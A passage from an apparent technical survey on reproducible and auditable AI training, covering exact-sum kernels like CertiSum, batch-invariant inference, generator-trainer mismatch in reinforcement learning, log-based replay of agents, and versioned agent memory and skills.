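OPEN-1B already relies on exact addition in its 8-bit layers, which multiply whole numbers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits. Exact addition of ordinary floating-point numbers is much slower, because the software has to allow for very large and very small numbers in the same sum. Rhyner and colleagues cite earlier methods that are up to 16 times slower than ordinary matrix multiplication. An ordinary 32-bit sum is often exact already, so their own method, CertiSum, checks for this and does extra work only where the check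 cannot confirm it.

CertiSum uses a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. Each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. Every number in a row is therefore a whole multiple of half the smallest scale in that row. When the chip multiplies two rows, the products are also whole multiples of a common unit. Adding them amounts to adding integers, although the chip does it in floating point.

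A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Let aₖ and bₖ be the integers in the two rows. The condition is

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴

If it holds, no partial sum can reach 2²⁴, whichever products the chip adds first. Every partial sum is then a whole number that the format can hold, and no addition rounds. (CertiSum also checks that the unit itself is neither too large nor too small for the format.)

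The condition uses absolute values because intermediate results can be large even when the total is small. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals only 1, but the absolute values add up to 200,000,001, far above the limit. As we saw earlier, the computed result of this sum depends on the order of the additions.

Whether a sum passes depends mostly on how much the scales vary. If all blocks in a row have the same scale, each integer is at most 12 and each product at most 144, so a sum of 100,000 products always passes. If some blocks in both rows have scales 16 times as large as the smallest, a product can reach 36,864, and 456 products that large would exceed the limit.

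Adding up the absolute products for every output would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum therefore computes three numbers for each row: the sum of its absolute values, its largest absolute value and the sum of its squares. These give three upper bounds on the sum of absolute products for any pair of rows. For example, the absolute products of the rows (3, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 1) add up to 12. The first bound is the sum of the first row times the largest value in the second, or 6 × 4 = 24. The second is the largest value in the first row times the sum of the second, or 3 × 7 = 21. The third is the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(14 × 21), or about 17.1. If the smallest bound is below 2²⁴, the ordinary result is exact. A multiplication with a million outputs may involve only 2,000 rows, so computing the three numbers for each row adds little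 work.

If this test fails, the ordinary result might still be exact, so CertiSum can try two tighter tests that take more computation. If those fail too, it recomputes the output with a method that cannot round, such as splitting the sum into shorter pieces or using integers several times as long. When several chips share the work, they keep their partial sums exact and round only after combining them. Blocks of 32 must also keep the same contents however the chips divide the data, because a block's contents determine its scale.

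In 200 training steps on educational web text, 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs could have been computed exactly with 24 bits, regardless of the order of addition. However, CertiSum skips the lightweight test for attention and nearly all the weight gradients, which together make up 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, and sends them directly to exact kernels.

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, from the same starting state and with the same data. With CertiSum, the losses were identical at every step, and so were the final weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' own kernels, the losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, with peaks of 13% and 20%.

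Another test on AMD chips changed the number of chips or the division of work every 40 steps. CertiSum's run still matched an uninterrupted run on one chip, while a version with ordinary 4-bit sums diverged at step 41, the first step after a change. This is stronger evidence than OPEN-1B's that a run can move between clusters of different sizes, though the test covered only 200 steps and at most four chips.

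The mathematical proof assumes that a chip returns the exact answer whenever a 32-bit number can hold it, which only testing can confirm. Chips often align several products and add them in one operation, and some might drop low digits in the process, so someone has to test each new chip. Exact addition also doesn't help with functions such as exponentials, so the researchers had to write shared definitions of these that give the same bits on both vendors' chips.

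### What the methods guarantee and what they cost

Many developers only need a run to repeat on the same cluster, which mainly requires replacing atomic additions. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which processors add their parts of the gradient in a fixed order. Waiting for their turn cuts the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by changing the order in which processors do their work. With four processors and four blocks of tokens, the first processor handles blocks 0, 1, 2, 3, the second handles 1, 2, 3, 0, the third handles 2, 3, 0, 1 and the fourth handles 3, 0, 1, 2. At any moment, each processor is adding to a different block's gradient, so none has to wait. Their schedules make the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as before. But on the longest sequences, this particular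 schedule was slightly slower than the original because the processors spent more time signalling to each other across the chip.

The training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, instead gives each processor its own memory buffer for its part of the gradient and adds up the buffers in a fixed order at the end, according to Yang and colleagues. The developers also replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library, which they report is as fast as the usual method or faster in most major cases. They want both repeatable training and batch invariance, meaning that the model's output for one request does not depend on which other requests it processes at the same time. They claim that the overhead is minimal.

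| System | What stays identical | Reported cost | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | A training step on ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower | Ordinary PyTorch training in a 16-bit format, while OPEN-1B used 8-bit arithmetic in most layers |
| CertiSum | The training state across AMD and NVIDIA chips and across divisions of the work | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step at larger inputs, 15.4% to 77.3% at smaller ones | The same design with ordinary 4-bit sums, on AMD chips |
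| FlashAttention-3, deterministic mode | Attention gradients in repeated runs on the same setup | Up to 37.9% lower speed | The same backward pass with atomic additions |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Results across repeated runs and across batches | "Minimal" | Standard matrix kernels, for the matrix library |

Rhyner and colleagues list the figures for OPEN-1B and CertiSum in the same "overhead" column of a comparison, but these figures don't show that CertiSum's approach has many times less overhead.

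The figure for OPEN-1B combines the slowdown from reproducibility with the speedup from 8-bit arithmetic. On eight chips, Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible kernels were 12.2 times slower than the PyTorch baseline when both used the 16-bit format bf16, and 6.8 times slower when the kernels used 8-bit arithmetic. The gap fell to 5.2 times on 48 chips, but mainly because the PyTorch version lost more of its speed to a slow network. Reproducible communication became slower relative to the baseline as the cluster grew. With six machines, adding up gradients between them took 3.5 times as long as with NVIDIA's library. On a faster network, the overall gap might well be larger.

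These figures also leave out the time spent hashing. The released run hashed its state at every step, which took about six seconds each time. With hashing included, OPEN-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second on 48 chips, while the PyTorch version was about 6.7 times as fast. The hashes are for auditing, and the run would repeat exactly without them. The run took 27.8 days of active training for 400 billion tokens, which would have taken about four days at the PyTorch version's speed.

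CertiSum's percentages, in contrast, compare one 4-bit system with another. Compared with bf16 training, CertiSum was up to 1.24 times as fast at larger inputs, but often slower at smaller ones. Its speed also depends on the training data. Switching from web text to computer code increased its time per step by 16% to 22%, mostly because of the extra checks and exact calculations, but hardly slowed the ordinary 4-bit version.

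The 37.9% figure applies only to the backward pass of attention. Qiang and colleagues expect that making other operations deterministic will slow them only slightly, so the slowdown of a whole training step should be much smaller. Their improvement of up to 1.28 times in the backward pass shrinks to about 5% on average for a complete model layer. Neither they nor the DeepSeek developers are trying to match bits across vendors, which is the part of OPEN-1B and CertiSum that adds the most overhead.

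For an agent that learns in small updates, even a large slowdown may be acceptable. If the furniture shop's Thursday training run takes ten minutes in ordinary PyTorch, a sevenfold slowdown adds an hour overnight. The slowdown would be harder to accept for an agent that updates its weights after every conversation. These estimates are rough because all the slowdowns were measured in training on fixed text or in isolated operations, not in training on an agent's experience.

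### OPEN-1B's instability and its higher loss

Reproducible training can still go wrong, and it goes wrong the same way every time. While developing OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues noticed the gradients slowly growing after about 116 billion tokens. Their 8-bit attention kernel returned zeros for one part of the gradient, and another parameter kept growing to compensate. The team fixed it by rescaling the numbers inside the kernel and removing the parameter.

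A different instability appeared after only about 2,000 steps, when the gradients in the first part of the network grew to more than 1,000. The team replaced the suspected causes one at a time, including the fixed order of addition and the deterministic data order, but the problem remained. It disappeared when they replaced the 8-bit layers with bf16 layers, so low precision had caused it rather than determinism.

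An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and the gap between neighbouring values is called the step size. OPEN-1B originally learned its step sizes along with its weights. The Adam optimizer divides each update by the size of past gradients, so even very small gradients can push a step size steadily in one direction. Once the step size was wider than the range of the weights, rounding erased most of the information in them. The resulting noise made the gradients larger, which made the problem worse.

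The usual remedy for instability in low-precision training is stochastic rounding. Suppose the computer can store a weight only in multiples of 0.01, and each training step should increase it by 0.001. Rounding to the nearest multiple discards the increase every time. Stochastic rounding instead adds 0.01 with a probability of one in ten, which gives the right increase on average. But the software must make a random draw for each number it rounds, and an auditor would have to reproduce every draw.

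Stochastic rounding can in principle repeat exactly if it uses position-based random numbers. But the team would have had to build a generator for these numbers into the optimizer, and they chose a simpler solution. At every step, the software now calculates the step size from the average size of the current weights. This involves no randomness and adds about 2% to the time per step, whereas giving up 8-bit arithmetic would have added about 70%.

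The released model, OPEN-1B, still learned less well than an ordinary one. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture in PyTorch with bf16, on the same data in the same order. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats (natural-log units) higher than the PyTorch model's, which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on geometric average.

The two runs differ in both their kernels and their precision, and the coarser 8-bit arithmetic is more likely than determinism to have caused this difference. A fixed order of addition can be somewhat less accurate than another order, but the error is still ordinary rounding, whereas 8-bit layers limit every weight to 256 values. The runs also diverged in a second measure, a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large, and the team attribute this to the 8-bit format.

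Determinism did play an indirect role. The team chose 8-bit arithmetic because reproducible bf16 was too slow, and they cite the overhead as one reason they trained on only 400 billion tokens. OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, trained on 4 trillion tokens and averages 31.9 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 25.4 for OPEN-1B. A full run with reproducible bf16 kernels would show how much of the 0.2 nats comes from the 8-bit format, but it would take about 36 days on the same 48 chips at the speed the team measured.

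## Recording experience so that an agent's learning can be replayed

OPEN-1B trained on a fixed stream of text, but an agent's actions produce some of its later training data. One different token can therefore change a tool call, its result, the reward and every later update.

Suppose the furniture shop trains its refund agent by reinforcement learning. A customer reports that a lamp never arrived. The agent can check the delivery company's website or pay the refund at once. A single number θ, which starts at 0, sets the probability of checking:

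p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Both actions therefore start at 50%. REINFORCE, the simplest training rule of this kind, changes θ by the product of the learning rate, the reward and the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. If the agent checks, that gradient is 1 − p, or 0.5. Suppose the agent checks, finds that the lamp did arrive, refuses the refund and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.5, and the agent will check in about 62% of later cases. If it instead pays at once, it earns no reward, so θ stays at 0 and it will still check in 50% of later cases.

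The two copies began with the same weights and the same customer, but a difference of one token led them to learn different behavior. They will now visit the website at different rates, see different pages and earn different rewards.

### One training cycle, and where two runs can part

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide each cycle of agent training into three stages: rollout, reward and training. The new weights then go back to the machines that generate actions, and the next cycle begins.

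In the rollout, the agent works through a task from start to finish, producing one episode. Even with a fixed seed, the tokens the model samples can depend on how the server groups its work. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, therefore wrote a sampler that computes its random numbers directly from the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the same inputs and seed now always give the same token. But the inputs include the model's probabilities, and when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. *AgriManager* (2026), which trains language models to make farming decisions, reports that a different chip model or driver can also change the choice in a near-tie, after which the rest of the episode diverges.

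Next, software picks the tool call out of the model's output, sends it to the tool and returns the result. If the software keeps only the text, the trainer has to split it into tokens again and may split it differently. For example, the model might have generated "refunded" as two tokens where the trainer encodes it as one, and training would then adjust the probability of a token that the model never generated. The software can prevent this by passing the original tokens to the trainer, a principle that LMSYS (2026) calls token-in-token-out.

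A tool call can return different results between runs because the website it reads has changed. Even if the page is the same, the call can take a different amount of time. verl, a widely used training library, offers bitwise reproducible rollouts only for single-turn episodes, according to its manual page *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*. In longer episodes, tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so the model's next requests reach the server in a different order. The verl developers regard this as inherent to multi-turn agents.

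If the reward comes from a script that compares the decision with the shop's rules, the score is the same every time. If another language model acts as the judge, it has the same sampling and rounding problems as the agent. If the reward is a customer's rating, it cannot be generated again, because the customer cannot repeat the original experience.

Another difficulty in training is that episodes finish at different times. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 training libraries, notes that a simple call can return in seconds while a long chain of reasoning and tool use can take hours. Waiting for the slowest episode can leave hundreds of chips idle. Most libraries therefore put finished episodes into a buffer and train on them while other episodes are still running.

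Suppose each update uses the first two episodes to finish. In the original run, these are about a lamp and a chair. In the repeat, the chair's tracking page loads three seconds late, so an episode about a sofa finishes before the chair episode and is used instead. The update then produces different weights, even if all three conversations are the same word for word. It also matters when the new weights reach the generator, because an episode in progress may start with one version of the weights and end with another.

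### Batch invariance

A server usually processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the agent's output even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes unrepeatable model outputs to changes in batch size. With many requests in a batch, each processor can compute the sums for a whole request on its own. With few, some processors would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them, which changes the rounding. Many programmers instead blame the race between processors that makes atomic additions unrepeatable in training. But calculating the next token usually involves no atomic additions, so the same batch gives the same bits on the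 same machine.

The wording of the refund agent's reply can depend on how many other people are using the server. Batch invariance, one of the aims of DeepSeek-V4's developers, removes this dependence.

The remedy is to add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used a single kernel configuration, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention was harder because it combines information from all the earlier tokens, which the software usually cuts into as many pieces as needed to keep the chip busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. The new kernel fixes the length of the pieces instead of their number, so with a length of 256, it always cuts those tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

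To test this, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

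Either wording is acceptable, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But in an agent's tool call, the outcome of a similar near-tie could determine which page the agent opens.

Deterministic generation was moderately slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS later measured an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, compared with 62% for the Thinking Machines version. The two figures come from different workloads, so they don't show exactly how much the software improved.

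### Splitting the model among more chips

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee identical results when the number of chips changes. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights among several chips. In some layers, each chip computes its own outputs in full. In others, each chip computes part of every sum, and the chips then add their parts together.

A single chip usually adds four partial results a, b, c and d as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two chips compute a + b and c + d separately and then add the two sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the grouping (a + b) + (c + d) in both cases. Four chips with one partial result each would also use this grouping. The method, called Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, applies the same branching pattern to much longer sums,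 both within a chip and between chips.

They gave four models competition mathematics problems, with fixed seeds. Each of the three smaller models ran in 12 configurations, which combined one, two, four or eight chips with three batch sizes. The largest didn't fit on one chip and ran in nine. On the AIME 2024 problems, the average number of different answers per problem was:

| Model | Configurations | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Batch-invariant and tree-based kernels |
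|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With ordinary kernels, three of the four models gave a different answer in every configuration. Batch invariance alone helped only on one or two chips, but the one-chip answer still differed from the two-chip answer. Achieving full agreement made Qwen3-8B 22% to 63% slower on four chips, with batch-invariant kernels accounting for 10 to 33 percentage points and tree-based kernels for another 5 to 30.

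### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Most reinforcement-learning systems run the model in two programs, one that generates actions quickly and a trainer that calculates the updates. The trainer has to recompute the probability of each chosen token, and because it uses different kernels, it gets slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

Let π_gen(a) be the probability that the generator gives action a, π_train(a) the probability that the trainer calculates, and R(a) the reward. Before scaling by the learning rate, the average REINFORCE update is the sum over all actions of

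π_gen(a) × R(a) × ∇ log π_train(a)

The rule assumes that the two probabilities are equal, which makes the training "on-policy". If they differ, the agent learns from actions that a slightly different model chose. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each action's contribution by π_train(a)/π_gen(a). If the generator gave an action a probability of 0.02 and the trainer calculates 0.03, the action's contribution is multiplied by 1.5.

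Small gaps can compound over a long answer. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% higher for each of 4,096 tokens, the probability of the whole answer would be about 60 times too high. Real errors partly cancel, but the remaining error may still be large.

To test the effect of differences between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen 2.5-VL model three times on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, around the time the gap between generator and trainer spiked near step 318. With importance weighting, training went smoothly. The gap, measured as KL divergence (0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical), stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. In the third run, the generator and the trainer matched bit for bit, so the KL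 divergence was 0 throughout, and training went smoothly without a correction. In this test, either an exact match or importance weighting, which takes less compute, was enough to prevent the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Their generator split the model across four chips, but their trainer did not. With tree-based kernels, the KL divergence was 0 and the model solved 73% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. They give only one score for each setup, so some of the difference could be due to chance. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports that an exact match gave higher rewards on the same model and kind of problem, though the run was 2.4 times slower.

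The benefit is less certain in larger models. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 50 steps with closely matched programs and saw no meaningful improvement in reward, though each step took 25% longer. The test may have been too short, since the collapse at Thinking Machines Lab came hundreds of steps later. But Jiang also cites a run at Fireworks, another AI company, that collapsed around step 20, while a bitwise-matched version remained stable. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) started from a setup with no mismatch and showed that small numerical disagreements alone can cause a collapse. Whether and how soon a collapse occurs seems to depend on the model and the training method.

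Two training runs can diverge even when the generator and trainer match exactly (a KL divergence of 0) in both, for example because a website changed overnight. Runs can also be repeatable without an exact match, if the generator and trainer disagree in the same way every time. LMSYS and the team behind slime, a training library, trained Qwen3-8B twice with the same setup and got identical curves, although they still listed an exact match between generator and trainer as future work. They published the curves but not hashes of the final weights, and the test apparently involved no tools.

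IsoExec lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the kernel version and the order of addition, and computes a SHA-256 hash of the list. The generator and the trainer must have matching hashes. Settings that cannot affect the bits, such as how much memory to reserve, go into a separate hash that may differ between the two. An operator who saved both lists with the experience log would have much of what an auditor needs to know about the update rule as it actually ran.

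### Recorded replay and re-execution

Tool makers often use "replay" for two different processes. In recorded replay, software returns the stored model and tool outputs instead of generating new ones. In re-execution, the checker computes the outputs or updates again and compares them with the record. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes an agent recorder whose "exact" replay mode runs nothing and only reports whether a run has the seeds and software record needed to repeat it exactly.

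In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) builds ActiveGraph, an agent system based on replaying a log of events. Each event in the log has an identifier, a type, its contents, a timestamp, the person or program that produced it, and the earlier event that caused it. The system rebuilds its working data by replaying the events in order and never edits that data directly.

His example is an agent that researches companies for an investor. The second event records the user's goal, to investigate a firm named Northwind Robotics. The third records that a planning program started in response, and the fourth records that this program created an entry for the company. That entry triggers another program that writes research questions, and the seventh event records that program's request to a language model. The log stores a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the model's name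 and the available tools. It then records the model's reply as another event under the same hash.

During replay, the planning program and the others run again. When one of them sends a request to the model, ActiveGraph hashes the request, finds the match in the log and returns the stored reply without calling the model. This only works if the programs around the model are deterministic, so they must take the time and any random values from the log instead of the computer. ActiveGraph doesn't prevent programs from breaking this rule, but its strict mode compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. Its permissive mode makes a fresh model call when a prompt has changed, so completing a permissive replay doesn't show that anything repeated.

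The full example covers three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. It runs offline from stored responses, and Nakajima got byte-identical logs when he repeated it. He claims determinism only for replaying an existing log, not for running the agent.

The same mechanism lets a developer branch off an old run. To change a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the developer can replay the first 149 steps from the log and run only the rest live. But the log has no replies to requests the agent never made. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) therefore counts a comparison between two policies as valid only if the recorded outputs include all those the alternative policy needs.

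ActiveGraph works only with agents written for it. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that instead records an existing agent's network traffic. A proxy between the agent and the internet saves every request and response. During replay, agrepl blocks all outgoing connections and answers each request from the recording. It also separates meaningful differences from noise in web servers' response headers.

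Mudasiru tested agrepl on five workloads with 250 replays in total and reports a perfect fidelity of 1.0. Replay cut the median step time by 98.3%, mainly because it didn't have to wait for a remote model or website. Even if the 250 successes were independent, they would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. They also come from repeating only five workloads, so they are weaker evidence of how well agrepl would replay other workloads.

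During replay, the software has to match each of the agent's requests to a stored response. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that returning responses in their original order fails if the agent looks up two facts in the opposite order, even when the order doesn't matter. It therefore matches each call by its arguments and its place in the session. The place in the session is needed because the refund agent might check the same parcel twice, with identical arguments, and get "in transit" and then "delivered". Replay also needs a fixed rule for calls that match no stored response, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) explicitly requires. For an audit, the safest rule is to stop and report the call.

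A perfect replay from stored responses proves that the recording contains the outside inputs the agent's program needed, and that the program handles them the same way each time. This is valuable for finding bugs, but it doesn't test the model. The replay would succeed even if the operator deleted the weights after recording, because the model's responses come from the file. It also doesn't test whether the website sent the stored page. Neither ActiveGraph's example nor agrepl's replays recompute a weight update, so they don't test the learning either.

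### A training cycle with a live website

*Proof of Execution* (2026) divides what an agent depends on into things that a checker can recompute, things that a checker can replay from a saved copy, and things that nobody captured. It adds that a successful replay shows consistency with the record, not that the outside world is still the same. Applied to one cycle of the refund agent's training, this gives:

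| Part of the cycle | Recompute or record? | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tokens, if the shop holds the weights | Recompute | Version of the weights, full context, seed, kernel settings |
| Tokens from a model that another company runs | Record | Request and reply |
| Extraction of the tool call | Recompute | Original tokens, code version |
| The delivery company's tracking page | Record | Complete response, time |
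| A refund payment | Record | Request and confirmation, since a live repeat could pay twice |
| Reward from a fixed script | Recompute | Script and its inputs |
| Reward from a customer's rating | Record | The rating |
| Choice of episodes for each update | Record | Episodes in each batch, in order |
| Weight update | Recompute | Starting checkpoint, settings and all of the above |

An auditor can re-execute the weight update from the recorded tokens, rewards and batches, provided that the trainer uses fixed-order arithmetic. This doesn't require restoring the website as it was when the agent used it. The order in which episodes finished is part of the recorded input, so it stays the same in the replay. The verl developers' warning about tool timing applies to running the agent live again, which this check avoids.

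The auditor can also check each of the agent's turns by giving the model the recorded conversation up to that point, having it compute the turn again, and comparing the tokens. Each check starts from the recorded conversation, including the stored tracking page, so one mismatch can't spread to the rest of the episode. Batch-invariant kernels make this much easier. vLLM's manual page *Batch Invariance* defines batch invariance as output that doesn't depend on batch size or the order of requests, so the auditor doesn't need to know what else the server was doing.

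Another option is to keep the agent away from live websites during training. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains educational agents in isolated copies of a workspace, with a scripted learner in place of a real student. It saves the workspace before the agent starts, after every tool call and at the end. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a similar system that rebuilds the files, services and sessions behind each action, and rejects the replay if their fingerprints don't match. A checker could then, in principle, recompute the environment as well as the agent, but the agent would learn only from situations in the simulation.

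Nobody appears to have published a run in which an agent learned with live tools and an outside party then re-executed its weight updates bit for bit. The closest results each meet only part of this standard. The test in verl compares the reward curves of two complete training runs, but its deterministic mode excludes multi-turn agents. *Dynamic Shaping* (2026) reports that retraining a small component around frozen models produced identical learned values and identical records for all 200 episodes, but the researchers repeated the training themselves and apparently used no live tools. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains agents over many turns, explicitly does not claim bitwise determinism for its kernels or for parallel environments.

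Similar scores are easier to find than identical weights. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three training runs of an agent with 8 billion weights. The runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in small choices, such as the learning rate in one of them. Their average scores differed by about 1.6 points on tasks like those in training and 2.0 points on other tasks. That is close enough to judge whether a training method works, but an auditor comparing hashes of the final weights would find that all three differ.

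## Learning kept in memory and skills instead of weights

An agent whose weights never change can still learn, because a language model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights. If the furniture shop's agent saves the note "gift cards always need a receipt" and its software adds the note to later prompts, the agent will probably handle the next gift card differently. The update changes a text file and computes no gradients, so it avoids the rounding problems of training, but repeating it can still produce a different result for other reasons.

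Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, uses two kinds of saved text, according to the manual page *How Claude remembers your project*. Users write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes from their corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. A lesson past that limit changes the file's hash but doesn't enter the prompt at the start of the session.

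Zhou and colleagues found that coding products mostly favour parts that people can inspect and edit. This makes oversight easier, because a manager can read and delete a note containing a rule about gift cards, but can't find and remove that rule from billions of weights.

Learning through text involves three operations:

new memory = W(old memory, trace, random draws)

notes in the prompt = R(memory, task)

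action = M(task, notes in the prompt, random draws)

W writes the lesson, R retrieves the notes that seem relevant, and M is the model with its fixed weights. A trace is the record of one piece of work, with its actions, tool results and feedback. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the first operation in nearly the same way, with a separate term for randomness in the update. Version numbers and hashes identify the memory exactly, but they don't make W, R or M repeatable.

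### One update, from trace to new version

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVOLUTION, a program that puts every change to a skill through the same cycle. Each skill is a text file whose header lists the version number, the version it came from, the traces the change was based on and the test result.

Suppose the shop's agent uses version 4 of a skill for damaged deliveries. EVOLUTION collects traces of its work and labels each one "version 4". A language model reads the traces of failures, finds that the agent often approves a refund before asking for a photograph, and proposes a revised skill in which the agent asks for the photograph first.

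The software tests this candidate on separate cases, and the candidate has to beat the current version by a set margin, δ. If δ is 5 percentage points and version 4 handles 30 of 40 test cases correctly, a candidate that handles 33 gains 7.5 points and becomes version 5. A candidate that handles 31 gains only 2.5 points, so the software keeps it as an inactive branch. Version 4 stays in the repository either way, and the operator can roll back by making it active again.

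Restoring one file may not undo everything that a bad update caused. While a faulty version 5 was active, the agent might have produced traces and then learned a second skill from them, for replacement parts. Rolling back the first skill would leave the second in place. The operator can find the second skill because EVOLUTION links traces to versions and versions to traces, and can use named snapshots to restore a whole set of skills together.

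Belikova and colleagues tested such updates on 382 office tasks from six jobs. One round of revision raised the share of tasks completed in full by 3.7 to 6.7 points, depending on model size. The gains were less reliable in their comparison of five update methods on skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations. After learning from narrow experience, one method, EvoSkill, gained 14.9 points on its training tasks but lost 2.7 on new ones. Another, Hermes, lost 1.4 points on new tasks after narrow experience but gained 18.0 after more diverse experience. EvoSkill, however, did slightly worse with more diverse experience.

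A skill can also be too specialized to transfer well to a different job. A PDF skill learned from project managers' tasks improved their results by 11.7 points, and one learned from data scientists' tasks improved theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two skills lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. An update gate that tests a skill only on the kind of work it was learned from would not detect this drop.

### Code with written instructions as a fallback

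The model must interpret a skill written in plain language each time it uses it. A skill written as code runs the same way each time, but it breaks when a web page it relies on changes. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) presents a system that keeps both forms in one notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code.

Each step of a skill has a short statement of its purpose, a written procedure and sometimes code. The state of the page is checked before and after the step. To open an order, for example, the code might click a button with a certain label, and the check afterwards might test whether the order number is on the page. If that check fails, the agent tries the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the statement of purpose alone. The notebook records which of these the agent tried and the result of each check.

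SKILL.nb also proposes code for a step when enough traces support it, and proposes going back to natural language if the code needs too many repairs. A whole skill moves from provisional to released, and later to retired if repairs take too many resources. The thresholds for these changes come from replaying old logs and choosing the least resource-intensive settings that keep the estimated rate of harmful changes within a set limit. Crossing a threshold only starts a review, and the stored skill changes only if the new version passes validation. The agent can't rewrite a released skill during a task.

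On 812 web tasks, SKILL.nb succeeded 53.7% of the time, compared with 49.8% for ReasoningBank, a system that keeps lessons as advice in the prompt. The difference was larger in repeated use. The researchers took tasks that had succeeded once and ran them three more times with reworded requests, different starting pages and no updates allowed. SKILL.nb kept 91.7% of its successes, and ReasoningBank kept 76.2%. When the researchers then let each system repair its failures, SKILL.nb recovered 72.9% of them and ReasoningBank recovered 63.0%. The regression rate, the rate at which an update breaks something that worked before, was 4.2% for SKILL.nb and 15.0% for ReasoningBank.

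Tests that removed individual parts of the system suggest why. On 258 of the harder tasks, the regression rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% without the checks, to 14.7% with only code, and to 8.8% with only words. These figures measure whether tasks succeeded, so they don't show that the agent took the same actions each time.

### What versioning leaves open

Even if the auditor has every version of the shop's memory and every hash matches, repeating the agent's learning can produce a different result, starting with the wording of the lesson, because a language model writes it.

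Storing the note solves much of this problem, since every later prompt can use the same words. But this is recorded replay, and only re-execution could show that the model wrote the note from the recorded conversation. The shop could instead use a deterministic rule to write notes, such as saving the manager's corrections word for word. The same corrections would then always produce the same notes, but the agent would have to work out the general lesson each time it read them.

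Retrieval is the next source of variation. Many systems turn each document into a list of numbers called an embedding, then look for the embeddings nearest to the question's. HNSW, a common method, avoids comparing the question with every document by linking similar documents and following the links towards the best match. The links depend on the order in which the software added the documents, so two indexes of the same collection can return different results.

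In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) measured this by running 50 questions 20 times each on 1,060 synthetic company documents. Sulpovar's company owns ContextNest, a system for managing the documents that agents read. The researchers compared results by Jaccard similarity, the number of documents two results share divided by the number that appear in either. When each search returns three documents, two shared documents give 2/4, or 0.5, and one gives 1/5, or 0.2.

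| Retrieval method | How it selects documents | Mean overlap | Questions with varying results |
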